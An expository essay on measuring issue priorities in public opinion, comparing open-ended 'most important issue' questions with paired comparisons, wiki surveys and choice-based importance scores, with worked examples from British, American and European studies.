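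AI systems have made it affordable to interview everyone. Haaland and colleagues report that an interviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4 cost less than ten cents per interview. Human reviewers judged 94% of its questions neutral and non-leading. The other 6% matter because a leading follow-up suggests answers, just as a list of options does.

Closed questions are vague too. Political scientists often ask people to place themselves on a scale from left to right, but Bauer, Barberá and colleagues, in *Is the left-right scale a valid measure of ideology?*, point out that "left" and "right" may mean different things to different people. They used open questions to find out what people meant by each word. Similarly, "the economy" in a paired comparison may mean prices to one person and jobs to another, and the researcher can't tell which from the choice alone.

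### Issues in the news

Another objection is that people name whatever has been in the news. *Measuring public opinion formation* notes that researchers who study the media's influence often use open answers to measure it. The day's events can affect what comes to mind. In one study that Haaland and colleagues describe, investors wrote down the first past stock market episode they thought of. The market's performance that day influenced which episode they recalled, which in turn influenced what they expected the market to do next.

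Answers that depend on the day of the survey are a poor guide to lasting priorities. But in the study, what came to mind also affected people's expectations, so it was more than noise. Allowing several answers lets people name a long-standing worry as well as the issue in that week's news, and asking why they chose an issue can show whether it has affected them personally. Repeating the question over several months is a better check, because neither technique shows what a person would have written in a quieter week.

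### Issues that people don't mention

People may also care about issues they leave out. *Categorizing Topics Versus Inferring Attitudes* suggests that this happens because people often use a narrow statement to express a broader attitude. Someone annoyed with the government might write about hospital waiting times in one survey and potholes in the next without having changed their mind. The paper proposes a statistical method for inferring what else a person might have said, based on the words people tend to use together. This could help recover attitudes that a count of topics misses, but the researcher would be relying on a model's guess about what someone would have written.

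Allowing several answers recovers some of the missing issues more directly, as it did for the health service in Ipsos's polls. Asking "Anything else?" may bring out a few more. But people tire or run out of ideas long before they have listed everything they care about, and they could leave an issue out because they forgot it, took it for granted or don't care about it. The researcher has to ask about the issue by name to find out which.

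## The case for making people choose between pairs

Paired comparisons ask about every issue by name, but their supporters' more important argument is that setting priorities means giving something up. A health service that can afford either more hospital beds or shorter waits for a doctor, but not both, learns little from hearing that patients want both. An open-ended answer also doesn't show what someone would give up for the issue they name.

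### Ratings and sacrifices

Rating scales also list every issue, but, like the ONS question with unlimited ticks, they don't make people choose between issues. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan explain in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* (2019) that people are reluctant to call an issue unimportant even if they care little about it. Issues often get into a survey because politicians and journalists are already discussing them, so calling one unimportant can feel like the wrong answer. In a paired comparison, people can rank one issue higher only by ranking the other lower.

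Still, respondents give up nothing when they choose "the cost of living" over "immigration" on a screen. The wording can at least remind them of the trade-off. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) describes a website that shows people pairs of hopes and fears about AI, tells them to imagine the world ten years from now, and asks, "What do you wish we spent the money on?"

Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan went further and made people accept something they disliked to get something they wanted. They counted an issue as important to a voter if disagreeing with a candidate about it made the voter less likely to support that candidate. Voters didn't have to know how much weight they gave the issue, because the researchers worked it out from the voters' choices.

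### Thirty-four British issues

The researchers wrote questions on 34 issues, each with five possible policies in a logical order. On Europe, for example, the first policy was a closer relationship with the European Union than Britain then had, and the last was complete withdrawal from the single market and all EU programmes. In January 2018, YouGov put the questions to 6,070 people who had already taken part in the British Election Study.

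Each person first gave their own position on seven issues that the software picked at random. They then saw two imaginary candidates, A and B, with random positions on three of those issues, and said whether they would vote for A, vote for B or were not sure. They did this three times. Someone who wanted close ties with Europe and generous foreign aid might have to choose between a candidate who agreed with them about Europe but would cut aid and one who offered the reverse.

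Researchers need to know people's own positions on an issue to measure how much it affects their votes. Suppose half the voters want the death penalty back, half don't, and everyone votes on that issue alone. A candidate who backs the death penalty gains as many votes as they lose, so a researcher who looked only at the candidates' average support would conclude that the issue had no effect.

To turn the choices into scores, Hanretty and colleagues placed the five policies for each issue along a line. The more heavily people penalised a candidate for being at one policy when they were at another, the further apart the two policies are. All 34 lines use the same units, so distances on different issues are comparable. The importance of an issue is then

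importance = Σ_k Σ_l p_k p_l |x_k − x_l|

Here p_k is the share of people who prefer policy k, x_k is that policy's place on the line, and the sums run over all five policies. The result is the average distance between two people picked at random, which is also how much a typical voter would mark down a candidate for holding another voter's opinion.

An issue therefore scores highly only if people care about it and disagree about it. If an issue has two policies, one unit apart, and the public is evenly split between them, its importance is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the policies were two units apart but 95% of people preferred the same one, people would care twice as much about getting their way, but the issue's importance would be only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.19.

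This is why private involvement in the National Health Service ranked only 23rd, with a score of 0.41. People heavily penalised candidates whose views on it were far from their own, but nearly 80% chose one of the two most public options and fewer than 5% chose one of the two most private. A minister would be seriously mistaken to conclude from the low rank that voters would tolerate privatisation.

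The death penalty scored highest at 0.85, but its lead over relations with the EU, at 0.84, was within sampling error. Nuclear weapons scored 0.75 and net migration 0.71. Britain had abolished the death penalty for murder in 1969. In the 2017 election campaign, the leader of the anti-EU party UKIP had backed bringing it back in some cases, but no other significant party mentioned it.

About six months earlier, the same people had answered an open question about the most important issue. Europe came first with 31%, followed by terrorism (13%), immigration (7%) and health (6%), while 13% left the question blank. Three terrorist attacks had taken place in the four months before that survey. The answers covered few issues beyond those already on the political agenda.

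Both methods put Europe at or near the top, so their results differ mostly on issues that were not in the news. The death penalty result means that many Britons would have changed their vote over the issue if the parties had taken different sides, though I don't think it means they privately considered it the country's biggest problem. That willingness to switch is worth knowing about, and an open question would probably miss it.

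The experiment may exaggerate even that. Respondents knew only the candidates' positions on three issues, and Hanretty and colleagues accept that people may have given weight to issues they would ignore in a real election. The death penalty is easy to have an opinion about, and people who paid less attention to politics gave it relatively more weight. The researchers checked whether issues with shorter or simpler wording scored higher, though, and found only weak associations that could easily be due to chance.

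Choosing between packages didn't put off less educated people any more than writing one word did, even though it sounds harder. People without qualifications answered "not sure" to the package choices 13 percentage points more often than graduates. On the open question, the gap in blank or "don't know" answers was almost exactly the same.

### Letting respondents write the list

Issues that divide social liberals from social conservatives generally scored higher than economic ones. But the researchers wrote the economic questions, many of which were about who should own or regulate an industry, and they acknowledge that other economic questions might have scored higher. The main objection to paired comparisons is that the results depend on the list of issues, which a researcher usually writes.

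Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy's solution in *Wiki surveys* is to let respondents add items while the survey is running. The organisers start with a question and some items of their own, called seeds. A respondent sees two randomly chosen items, picks one or clicks "I can't decide", and then gets another pair, for as long as they like. They can type in an idea of their own at any point, and if the organisers approve it, later respondents vote on it too.

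A new idea starts with no votes, so Salganik and Levy's website shows pairs with fewer votes more often. A pair that nobody has judged is normally ten times as likely to appear as one with nine votes. Respondents can't choose their pairs, which makes it hard for campaigners to push up a favourite.

The votes are very incomplete. New York City ran a wiki survey about making the city greener, and its final analysis covered 269 ideas and 1,397 respondents. That makes 375,793 possible person-idea combinations, but the survey had only 26,604 usable votes.

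Salganik and Levy fill the gaps with a version of Thurstone's model. They imagine a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each idea, in which the entry v_ja is how much respondent j values idea a. The chance that this person chooses idea a over idea b is

P(j chooses a over b) = Φ(v_ja − v_jb)

They also assume that different people's values for the same idea form a bell curve around an average. The software looks for entries that fit both the votes and this assumption. If someone has voted on an idea, their entry reflects both their own votes and the average. If they never saw the idea, the software estimates their entry from what other people thought of it.

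An idea's score is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would pick it over a randomly chosen rival, multiplied by 100. Suppose there are two rivals, and one person values an idea 0.5 more than the first and 0.25 less than the second. Its chances of winning are 69% and 40%, so its score for that person is about 55. The final score is the average over all respondents.

These estimates could mislead if the people who saw an idea differ from those who didn't, or if frequent voters differ from everyone else. Salganik and Levy give the example of a city where vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans vote more often. The software would then overestimate how many people want more bike racks.

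### New ideas in New York and at the OECD

The New York survey ran from October 2010 to January 2011. The Mayor's Office supplied 25 seed ideas, and respondents sent in 464 more, of which the office accepted 244. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents. The top idea was to ban fracking, a method of drilling for gas and oil, in the area that supplies the city's drinking water. Officials said they would have written something more general about protecting the watershed. Another popular idea was to let ships in port use the city's electricity so they could turn off their engines. City staff might not have made this a priority because it involved both energy and freight.

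The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, ran a similar survey on education. Respondents contributed seven of the survey's top ten ideas.

Respondents did well in these results partly because they contributed many more ideas than the officials. They wrote 91% of the ideas in New York's final pool and 81% of the OECD's, so if every idea had an equal chance, they would have had about nine of the top ten in New York and eight at the OECD. Their ideas scored lower on average than the officials' seed ideas but varied more, and a large, varied collection usually includes some very good ideas. An organisation that wants the best few can ignore the bad ones, so these results are still a strong argument for asking respondents for ideas.

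The scores also do not represent the public, because both organisations relied on people who chose to take part. New York publicised its survey at community meetings and on social media.

### A wiki survey on making AI safe

A later survey had a more representative sample. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked 1,000 Americans to complete a prompt about making AI safe for the public that ended, "I want to make sure". OpenAI had agreed to consider the results. According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool and participants wrote 44, but all five of the top statements came from participants.

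The top statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too heavily on something they don't understand. The second, with 66, was that there should be enough regulation to make AI good for society. The lowest, with 20, was in favor of scrapping regulation and letting AI "run wild". A statement that AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons scored only 35, though someone coding written answers might have put it in the same "regulation" category as the statement that came second.

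Unlike in New York, the number of statements participants wrote can't explain this result, because they wrote only about a third of the total. If the top five places had been assigned at random, participants' statements would have taken all five about three times in a thousand.

Another possible explanation is that participants' statements were added late and received few votes. An average statement can score highly by luck if only a few people judge it. The report doesn't give each statement's vote count or the date it was added, but a calculation gives a rough idea of how few votes this would take. Salganik and Levy's website calculates a quick score by adding one to an item's wins, dividing by its votes plus two, and multiplying by 100. Suppose the 2023 survey did the same, and all 44 participants' statements were really average, winning half their comparisons in the long run. The fifth-placed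 statement scored 63, so luck would have to lift five of them to at least that score.

| Votes on each statement | Chance that an average statement scores 63 or more | Expected number out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 5.8 |
| 50 | 3.2% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.3 |

Luck may have added a few points to some of the winners, but it probably doesn't explain why all of the top five came from participants. It could easily have done so if each statement had received only about 20 votes. But even if the 1,000 participants had cast only ten votes each, the average statement would have appeared 147 times. To appear only 20 times, a statement would have had to be added in roughly the last two days of the two-week survey, and fewer still could have appeared so rarely if the site gave new statements extra votes.

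The wording is a more likely explanation. The organisers wrote their statements with specific tests of AI systems in mind, such as whether a model pretends to be human. Participants' statements were sometimes much broader. The fourth-placed statement was only that AI should help people and not hurt them, which hardly anyone would oppose. The third combined fact-checking, detecting hate speech and planned violence, and refusing harmful questions. A statement with several popular demands has an advantage over a statement with one, and a company that wants to act on the result still has to decide which part people were voting for.

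The organisers also controlled what participants could add. They removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they couldn't act on. Their example of the last was a statement that humanity shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. Because such statements were removed, the ranking can't show how many people hold this coherent opinion. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* (2023) confirms that the organisers rephrased some statements and deleted others. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the organisation whose platform hosted the survey, concludes that the public expanded the experts' agenda. This is fair, but the experts decided which additions to accept.

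### Dynamic Surveys

In *Dynamic Surveys*, Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues (2026) describe a system that asks an open question and a follow-up based on the answer. Meanwhile, a language model, GPT-4o, sorts the first answer into themes, adding new ones when necessary. The respondent then rates and ranks all the themes. The full ranking implies a choice for every pair, although respondents don't compare the pairs directly.

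In one trial, 52 students wrote questions they would like to ask a technology recruiter. The table shows the themes in order of their final ranking.

| Theme | Written answers | Students who agreed it would be helpful | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and training | 9 | 100% | 68 |
| Qualities of top students | 24 | 93% | 57 |
| Presenting yourself well | 25 | 97% | 51 |
| Career paths | 5 | 94% | 38 |
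| Working environment | 1 | 88% | 13 |
| Policy and technology | 2 | 67% | 0 |

The students' top-ranked theme had come up in only nine written answers, far fewer than either of the next two. Almost everyone agreed that the first five themes would be helpful, so the ranking separated them much better than those ratings did. In a second trial, 41 students wrote about gaps in their engineering courses. They ranked career preparation first, although they had mentioned it only 10 times and matching courses to the job market 20 times.

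The two questions differed in subject as well as format, so the results don't by themselves show that people put different things first when they have to choose. The rating question was about students' own goals and experiences, while the ranking question was about what would help the group. A student could write about presenting themselves well because that was their own worry, and then rank interviews first because everyone has to do them.

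Lei and colleagues deliberately gave lower scores to themes that few people had ranked, to keep luck from putting a theme near the top, as might have happened in the AI survey. A good idea from one of the last students would therefore have had little chance of winning. The researchers suspect that themes added late distorted the lower half of the engineering list.

### People who think two things matter equally

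A strict paired comparison makes people choose even if they consider both items equally important. The simplest solution is to let them say so. Respondents clicked "I can't decide" in 10% of New York's responses, and Hanretty and colleagues included "not sure" as a middle answer. But someone may click such a button because they don't understand an item or want to move on. People can also use the button to manipulate the results. In an earlier wiki survey, someone clicked "I can't decide" repeatedly until their favourite idea appeared, so the website now ignores any vote that comes straight after a skip.

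Researchers can also ask about each pair twice. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) had 1,649 American adults choose between pairs drawn from five values for AI systems, such as honesty and autonomy, and then repeated each pair with the options reversed. People made the same choice both times for 79% of pairs. They took nine seconds longer over the pairs where their choice changed, and the researchers conclude that inconsistent answers resemble indifference and are not just carelessness.

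People gave inconsistent answers on 21% of pairs, but they may have lacked a firm preference more often than that. Someone who chooses at random will give the same answer twice half the time, so if all the inconsistency came from random choices, people had no firm preference on about 41% of pairs. If indifferent people instead always picked the option on the left, they would contradict themselves every time, and 21% would be about right. People may also take longer because they care deeply about both values and find the choice painful, rather than because they are indifferent.

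### How much more one thing matters

A single choice doesn't show whether someone slightly prefers an item or would give up almost anything for it. Combining many people's choices in a Bradley-Terry model gives each item a strength, but this mixes up how many people prefer an item with how much they prefer it. If 60% of people slightly prefer shorter waits and 40% desperately want more beds, shorter waits win by 60 to 40, and the result would be the same if the 60% felt strongly and the 40% only slightly. Paired choices also can't show whether people care about any of the items, since something has to come first even on a list of trivial complaints.

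Asking people to choose between packages of policies partly measures how strongly they feel about each issue. If someone supports a candidate who agrees with them about Europe but disagrees about two other issues, Europe must matter more to them than the other two combined. Hanretty and colleagues' scale relies on many choices of this kind.

A cheaper option is to add ratings. *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026) describes a survey in which students first rated their concern about 18 ethical statements on AI from 1 to 5, then judged all 15 pairs of six principles, including privacy and fairness. The survey therefore measures both how worried students are and which concerns worry them more. The ratings help less when someone gives every statement a 5.

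### Tiring tasks and odd pairs

Making choices can be tiring. Some students in Lei and colleagues' trials found their survey too long, and one mentioned having ten or more options to rank. In Mitic and colleagues' study, the typical person took almost 14 minutes to make twenty choices, though each choice described a detailed situation. Comparing two short labels should be much quicker.

Wiki surveys let people stop whenever they like. In both of Salganik and Levy's case studies, keeping only the first ten responses from people who gave at least ten would have discarded about three-quarters of the data. But this freedom also gives enthusiasts more influence. The website's quick score counts every vote equally, so someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. The full model corrects for this, but it took about 36 hours to run for each survey.

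Random pairing also meant that Hanretty and colleagues' respondents sometimes saw two candidates with identical positions on all three issues. Three-quarters answered "not sure", but the rest picked one anyway. The researchers analysed these pairs separately, so the answers didn't affect the importance scores.

Overlapping items cause more trouble because the answers look normal. In the AI survey, someone might have had to choose between preventing misinformation and a longer statement that included fact-checking. Organisers can reduce the overlap by splitting long statements into separate demands before anyone votes on them, but in a wiki survey that means rewriting what respondents said.

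## The view that the two questions ask about different things

Some researchers think open questions and paired comparisons ask people about different things, so neither answer is wrong. A homeowner can say that the leaking roof is the biggest problem with the house and that the kitchen matters most to them, without contradicting themselves. In the same way, a voter could name immigration as the country's most important problem and still choose health when asked which of the two matters more. Supporters of either method, by contrast, usually assume that both measure the same thing, and argue about which does it better.

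### How important an issue is and how badly it is going

The best-known version of this argument comes from the political scientist Christopher Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, a working paper that the journal *Electoral Studies* published in 2005. He pointed out that "most important problem" combines two things. One is importance, the weight a person gives an issue when judging politicians. The other is how far the present situation is from what the person wants. An important issue may be going well, and a serious problem may concern something the person hardly cares about, so Wlezien multiplies the two:

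important problem = importance × size of the problem

The most important problem is the issue with the highest product of weight and problem rating. Suppose a voter gives health a weight of 0.5 and immigration a weight of 0.3, and spreads the rest over other issues. On a scale from 0 (no problem) to 1, the voter rates health at 0.4 and immigration at 0.8. Health then scores 0.20 and immigration 0.24, so the voter names immigration. In a paired comparison of which issue matters more to them, the same voter would choose health. If the government halved the immigration problem, immigration's score would drop to 0.12 and the voter would start naming health, even though the health service had not worsened and the voter cared about it no more than before.

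Issues that are going well drop out of the answers to the open-ended question. Few people name the environment as a problem when it is clean, or security when the country is safe. They may still value these things highly, and even vote for the government that looked after them. A minister who treated the open answers as a list of priorities might cut the budgets of the services that work best.

Wlezien tested his argument on Gallup's American polls from 1973 to 2000. He measured the economy with an index of leading indicators, which signals where the economy is heading, and the threat from abroad by the percentage of Americans who disliked Russia minus the percentage who liked it. Together these two measures accounted for about 73% of the variation over time in mentions of economic problems and just under 60% of the variation in mentions of foreign affairs.

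The same two measures accounted for 68% of the variation in mentions of everything else. When the index worsened by one point, economic mentions rose by about 1.4 percentage points, while foreign mentions fell by 0.5 and other mentions by about 1. The economy had displaced those other issues in people's answers, though people may still have cared about them.

Some of the 73% could still reflect importance. A recession may make the economy both a bigger problem and more important to people, and Wlezien's figures can't separate the two effects. They also explain why an issue's share rises and falls over the years, not why one issue outranks another in a single survey.

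A second test supports him, though. If mentions of defence measured its importance, the public should have reacted more strongly to changes in military spending in years when more people mentioned defence. Wlezien found no sign of this between 1973 and 1994. After he removed the part of the answers that the economy and dislike of Russia could explain, politicians seemed to follow public opinion more closely when mentions were high, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

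Many British polls ask about the most important "issue", which sounds more neutral than "problem". Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the two wordings using British data and found very similar answers. Asking about an "issue" may come slightly closer to measuring importance, but the answers still depend mostly on how badly things are going. Jennings and Wlezien (2015) later found that answers about the most important problem and people's preferences on public spending measure very different things.

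Closed questions can have the same ambiguity. *Who prioritises what?*, by Off and Trastulli, analyses a German survey that gives people a list of issues and asks how concerned they are about each. It accepts that "concerned" may mix the priority people give an issue with a negative view of it. Changing from an open question to a list therefore does not by itself separate importance from how badly things are going. A paired comparison that asks which issue is the "bigger problem" would also combine the two.

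### The national agenda and people's own votes

The phrase "most important issue" also doesn't specify to whom the issue is important. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, distinguishes a personal reading of the question from a contextual one. People who take the personal reading name the issue most important to them, while those who take the contextual reading name the one they see at the top of the national political agenda, even if it isn't their own priority.

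Johns tested the two readings with data from the 2005 British Election Study. If people were naming their own priorities, they should have known more than others about the issue they named and given it more weight when they voted. But many of those who named an issue that was prominent in the campaign were not particularly knowledgeable about it or influenced by it. Johns concludes that most people take the contextual reading, and that the question is a poor guide to which issues decide votes.

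In the study's internet panel, immigration was the most common answer before the campaign. The UK Data Service's *British Election Study, 2005* records that 1,381 people named it and another 345 named asylum seekers, compared with 1,043 for the health service. If Johns is right, an unknown number of those who named immigration or asylum seekers were reporting what the country was arguing about. They could have picked health in a paired comparison about their own priorities without changing their minds.

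However, someone may care intensely about one issue and still vote on another, because the parties agree about the first or because no party seems able to deal with it. Johns's results are therefore stronger evidence that the open answers don't predict votes than that people don't care about the issues they name.

### The country, the world and the future

Researchers can remove some of the ambiguity by specifying the place and time, which makes a surprisingly large difference to the answers. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, suspected that the usual American question hid concern about global warming because it asks only about the country today. In September 2009 they randomly divided 906 adults into four groups and asked each group a different open question. The table shows the percentage in each group whose first answer fell into either of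 two categories.

| The question asked for | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| The most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| The most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| The world's most serious future problem "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% |

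Global warming and the environment rose from 1% of answers to first place, although the question's format stayed the same. The researchers found similar results in a telephone survey of 1,005 adults that November. Environmental answers rose from 2% with the usual question to 21% with the longest wording, while economic answers fell from 54% to 16%.

A third experiment tested twelve wordings on 3,486 people online. Only about 2% of the people invited took part, but where the wordings overlapped, the results closely matched those of the two better samples. When the question was about the country today, 1% gave an environmental answer. Asking about the country's future raised this to 4%, asking about the world today raised it to 6%, and asking about the world's future raised it to 19%. Adding "if nothing is done to stop it" brought it to 21%. Replacing "important" with "serious" made no detectable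 difference.

Yeager and colleagues don't consider the usual question flawed, and they recommend asking both. They also found that 76% of people in the telephone survey wanted the government to put "a great deal" or "a lot" of effort into serious future problems. This doesn't show that people would put those problems ahead of jobs, because the question didn't ask them to give anything up.

### The country and people's own lives

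People also give different answers when asked about the country and about their own lives. In the YouGov survey for Best for Britain, 52% of people put immigration in their top three for the country, but only 26% did so for themselves and their community. Even among Labour voters who were considering Reform UK, whose votes might depend on immigration, the shares were 89% and 43%.

Among all 2024 Labour voters, 56% chose the cost of living for the country and 62% chose it for themselves and their community, while immigration fell from 34% to 13%. A paired comparison between the two issues would therefore favour the cost of living much more heavily if it asked about people's own lives.

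Best for Britain concludes that politicians and the media are inflating concern about immigration, which for most people isn't based on experience. This may be partly true, but the figures don't prove it, because people can sincerely worry about immigration's effects on the country without expecting to notice them in their own street. Opinium's *Local vs. national issues*, a poll from George Osborne's time as chancellor, found a similar drop for immigration, from 48% when people were asked about Britain to 20% when they were asked about themselves and their families. Defence and foreign affairs also halved, from 14% to 7%, and few people would call defence unimportant just because they seldom encounter it at home. The economy rose from 36% to 46%.

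The pattern extends beyond Britain. *An analysis of the public's personal, national and EU issue priorities* (Bevan, Jennings and Wlezien, 2016) used surveys from 2011 to 2013 in 27 European countries. The surveys asked each person to choose up to two issues facing them personally, up to two facing their country and up to two facing the European Union. The economy ranked first on all three questions during the eurozone crisis, but the order of the other issues differed. On average, 8.4% chose immigration as an issue for their country and 3.0% as one for themselves, while 8.8% chose pensions for their country and 14.4% for themselves.

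The answers that individuals gave about different levels were only weakly correlated, at between 0.03 and 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Correlations between rare answers are bound to be low when one is more common than the other. Even if everyone who chose immigration for themselves had also chosen it for their country, these percentages would give a correlation of only about 0.58. The actual figures are well below that, and Bevan and colleagues conclude that people normally give different answers for each level.

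### Murder, inflation and 39 other problems

Most of this evidence comes from open questions and lists. Lauderdale and Blumenau (2023), in *Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems*, show that wording can also change the results of paired comparisons. They separate three judgments that someone might make about a problem, which are how bad one instance of it is, how bad it is for society, and how much priority the government should give it. The simplest way to connect them is

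badness for society = number of instances × badness of one instance

value of government action = effectiveness of government action × badness for society

Their example is murder and inflation. One murder is far worse than one person's loss from rising prices, but inflation affects everyone and very few people are murdered. Suppose a country of 60 million people has 600 murders a year, and one murder is as bad as 50,000 people's losses from a year of inflation. If each person's loss from inflation counts as one unit of harm, murder does 30 million units and inflation does 60 million, so inflation is the worse problem for society.

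The government might still have good reason to deal with murder first. If the same budget could prevent 10% of the murders but only 2% of the harm from inflation, spending it on preventing murder would avoid 3 million units of harm, compared with 1.2 million for inflation. A person who believed these figures could correctly answer three different questions with murder, inflation and murder.

In January 2023, Lauderdale and Blumenau tested the framework on 1,763 people in the UK and 2,304 in the US. From newspapers, they compiled a list of 41 problems, ranging from mass shootings to graffiti. They randomly assigned each person one of three questions, which that person answered for six random pairs:

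- "Which of these do you think is worse?"
- "Which of these do you think is a worse problem in the [US/UK]?"
- Which of the two should be the "higher priority" for their government?

For the first question, each item described a single case, such as a young person killed by a gang. For the other two questions, each item described the general problem, such as gangs killing young people. Respondents could also answer that the two items were about the same. The researchers turned the choices into scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. The table ranks some of the problems by their average score in the two countries.

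| Problem | Worse in one instance | Worse for the country | Priority for government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass shootings | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Gangs killing young people | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Deaths in car accidents | 6 | 18 | 23 |
| Children going hungry | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Deaths from shark attacks | 13 | 41 | 41 |
| Rising prices | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Illegal immigration | 24 | 12 | 14 |

A pollster could truthfully report that paired comparisons put rising prices 20th, second or first. Each problem appeared about 170 to 225 times per question in each country, so a difference of a few places may be chance. The changes in rank for rising prices and shark attacks are far too large to be chance.

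The framework also predicted which problems would do better on one question than on another. The researchers separately asked people how often each problem occurs and how easily the government could reduce it. Problems that people considered common tended to do better on the second question than on the first, and problems they thought the government could reduce tended to do better on the third than on the second. Both patterns appeared in both countries.

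Some changes of wording had a larger effect than others. Between the first two questions, both the question and the items switched from one case to the whole country, and the correlation between the scores was 0.65 in the UK and 0.74 in the US. Between the last two, which used identical items, it was 0.94 and 0.90. People seem to have thought that the worst problems for the country were generally the ones the government should fix.

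The choice of question can also change how divided a country looks. In the US, the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' scores was 0.75 for single instances but 0.36 for society and 0.38 for government priorities. American conservatives ranked illegal immigration first of the 41 as a government priority, and liberals ranked it 35th. In the UK, the left and right agreed fairly closely on all three questions, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.82.

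### Asking both questions in the same words

If open questions and paired comparisons give different top priorities because they ask about different things, their results should differ less when both ask about the same thing. A researcher could test this by asking "What is the most important issue facing the country today?" and then, for each pair, "Which of these is the more important issue facing the country today?" If the researcher also grouped and counted the issues in comparable ways, little difference should remain.

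The objection is that the gap may remain even when both questions ask about the country. The best-worst survey by Brufatto and Edwicker asked about issues facing the country, as the usual open question does, yet the cost of living still ranked above immigration. The next month, immigration came first in Ipsos' *Issues Index October 2025 (Public)* (2025), with 268 of 1,002 adults naming it as the most important issue facing Britain today. Also in October, the ONS asked about important issues facing the UK today and found the cost of living first, at 87%, and immigration fourth, at 61%. All three surveys asked about nearly the same place and time. But Ipsos counted one issue per person, the ONS counted as many as people chose, and Ipsos had no single category for the cost of living, so the way answers were counted may explain much of the difference.

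An older example avoids part of that problem, because both polls let people name several issues. Full Fact's *Europe is more important, now you mention it* compares two polls about the important issues facing the country. Without a list, 6% of people named Europe, compared with 17% when prompted with one. A list evidently reminds people of issues they consider important but don't think of unaided. These were separate polls, though, so experiments that vary only the format provide a better test.

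People may understand the same wording differently in the two formats. Someone answering an open question about the country's most important issue may name what is dominating the news, as Johns found, but may compare the harm done by two issues when both are on the screen. Supporters of this view could therefore explain any gap that remains under identical wording as a difference in understanding, and no result would count against them. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance how people will understand each format and check it separately, for example by asking respondents afterwards whether they had named their own priority or the country's main topic of debate.

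## The view that people form their priorities while answering

In all the explanations so far, people already have their priorities when they start the survey. Some psychologists and political scientists doubt that most people have a finished ranking by then. They think people often form a preference as they answer, from what they remember and what the question shows them, and they call the result a constructed preference. On this view, a voter who types "immigration" and then picks the cost of living over it has not changed their mind, because they had no settled priority beforehand. The voter did a different task in each format, and each task helped to produce its own answer.

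### Answers from the top of the head

The political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that people hold a mixture of "considerations", meaning reasons for taking one side of an issue or the other. Someone asked about defence spending might think of waste at the Pentagon or of a hostile foreign power.

Their model has three assumptions. Most people hold conflicting considerations. When asked a question, they remember only some of these, partly by chance, though they are more likely to remember those they have thought about recently. They then answer with the average of what they remember. Someone who rarely thinks about the subject may remember only one consideration, which then decides the answer.

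Zaller and Feldman wanted to explain why survey answers are unstable. In 1980, the National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys of American voters, put the same questions to the same people six months apart. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion and choose almost at random. Christopher Achen and others replied that nearly everyone has a stable opinion, which vague questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman take a position between these two. If 80% of someone's considerations are liberal and they answer from one picked at random, they will sound conservative one time in five, even if their views haven't changed.

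In May 1987, interviewers asked 457 Americans about the considerations behind their answers to survey questions, and they re-interviewed 360 of them in June. Just after answering each question, a random half said what had gone through their minds. The other half discussed the main ideas in each question before answering it. Depending on the issue, between 36% and 48% of the first half showed mixed feelings, compared with about 75% of the second. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more government spending, saying the schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts, saying government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

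Among people who explained their answers afterwards, those whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer in both months 87% to 96% of the time. For those whose remarks were evenly balanced, the figure was 50% to 59%, though each question had only seven to eleven such people.

Making people think before they answered didn't make their answers steadier, and the answers of less politically informed people became less steady. This contradicts another of the view's predictions, that extra thought should steady answers by bringing more considerations to mind. The result may be partly an accident of the design. The version without the extra thinking offered people an easy way to say they had no interest in the issue, and 38% of the less informed gave no opinion, compared with 4% in the other version, so the less informed people who did answer were no longer comparable across the two versions.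 Zaller and Feldman also suggest that asking people to discuss an issue makes them focus on arguments at the expense of their feelings. Either way, a pollster can't assume that telling people to think hard will reveal what they really want.

### One voter, two formats

Zaller and Feldman wrote about opinions for and against policies, but their reasoning also applies to priorities. A voter might have five reasons to worry about the cost of living and three to worry about immigration. If immigration is in the news, each of those three reasons might be three times as likely to come to mind as each reason to worry about the cost of living.

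An open question lists no items, so the voter has to search their memory and answers with the issue that the first reason they recall supports. The reasons for choosing immigration have a total weight of nine and those for choosing the cost of living have a total weight of five, so the voter writes "immigration" 9 times out of 14 (64%).

A paired comparison supplies both items, so the voter doesn't need to think of the cost of living unaided. Seeing it next to immigration may also prompt them to ask which is worse. Suppose this cancels the boost from the news, so that all eight reasons are equally likely to come up. If the voter answers from a single reason, they choose the cost of living 63% of the time (5 out of 8). If they recall three reasons and go with the majority, they choose it 71% of the time.

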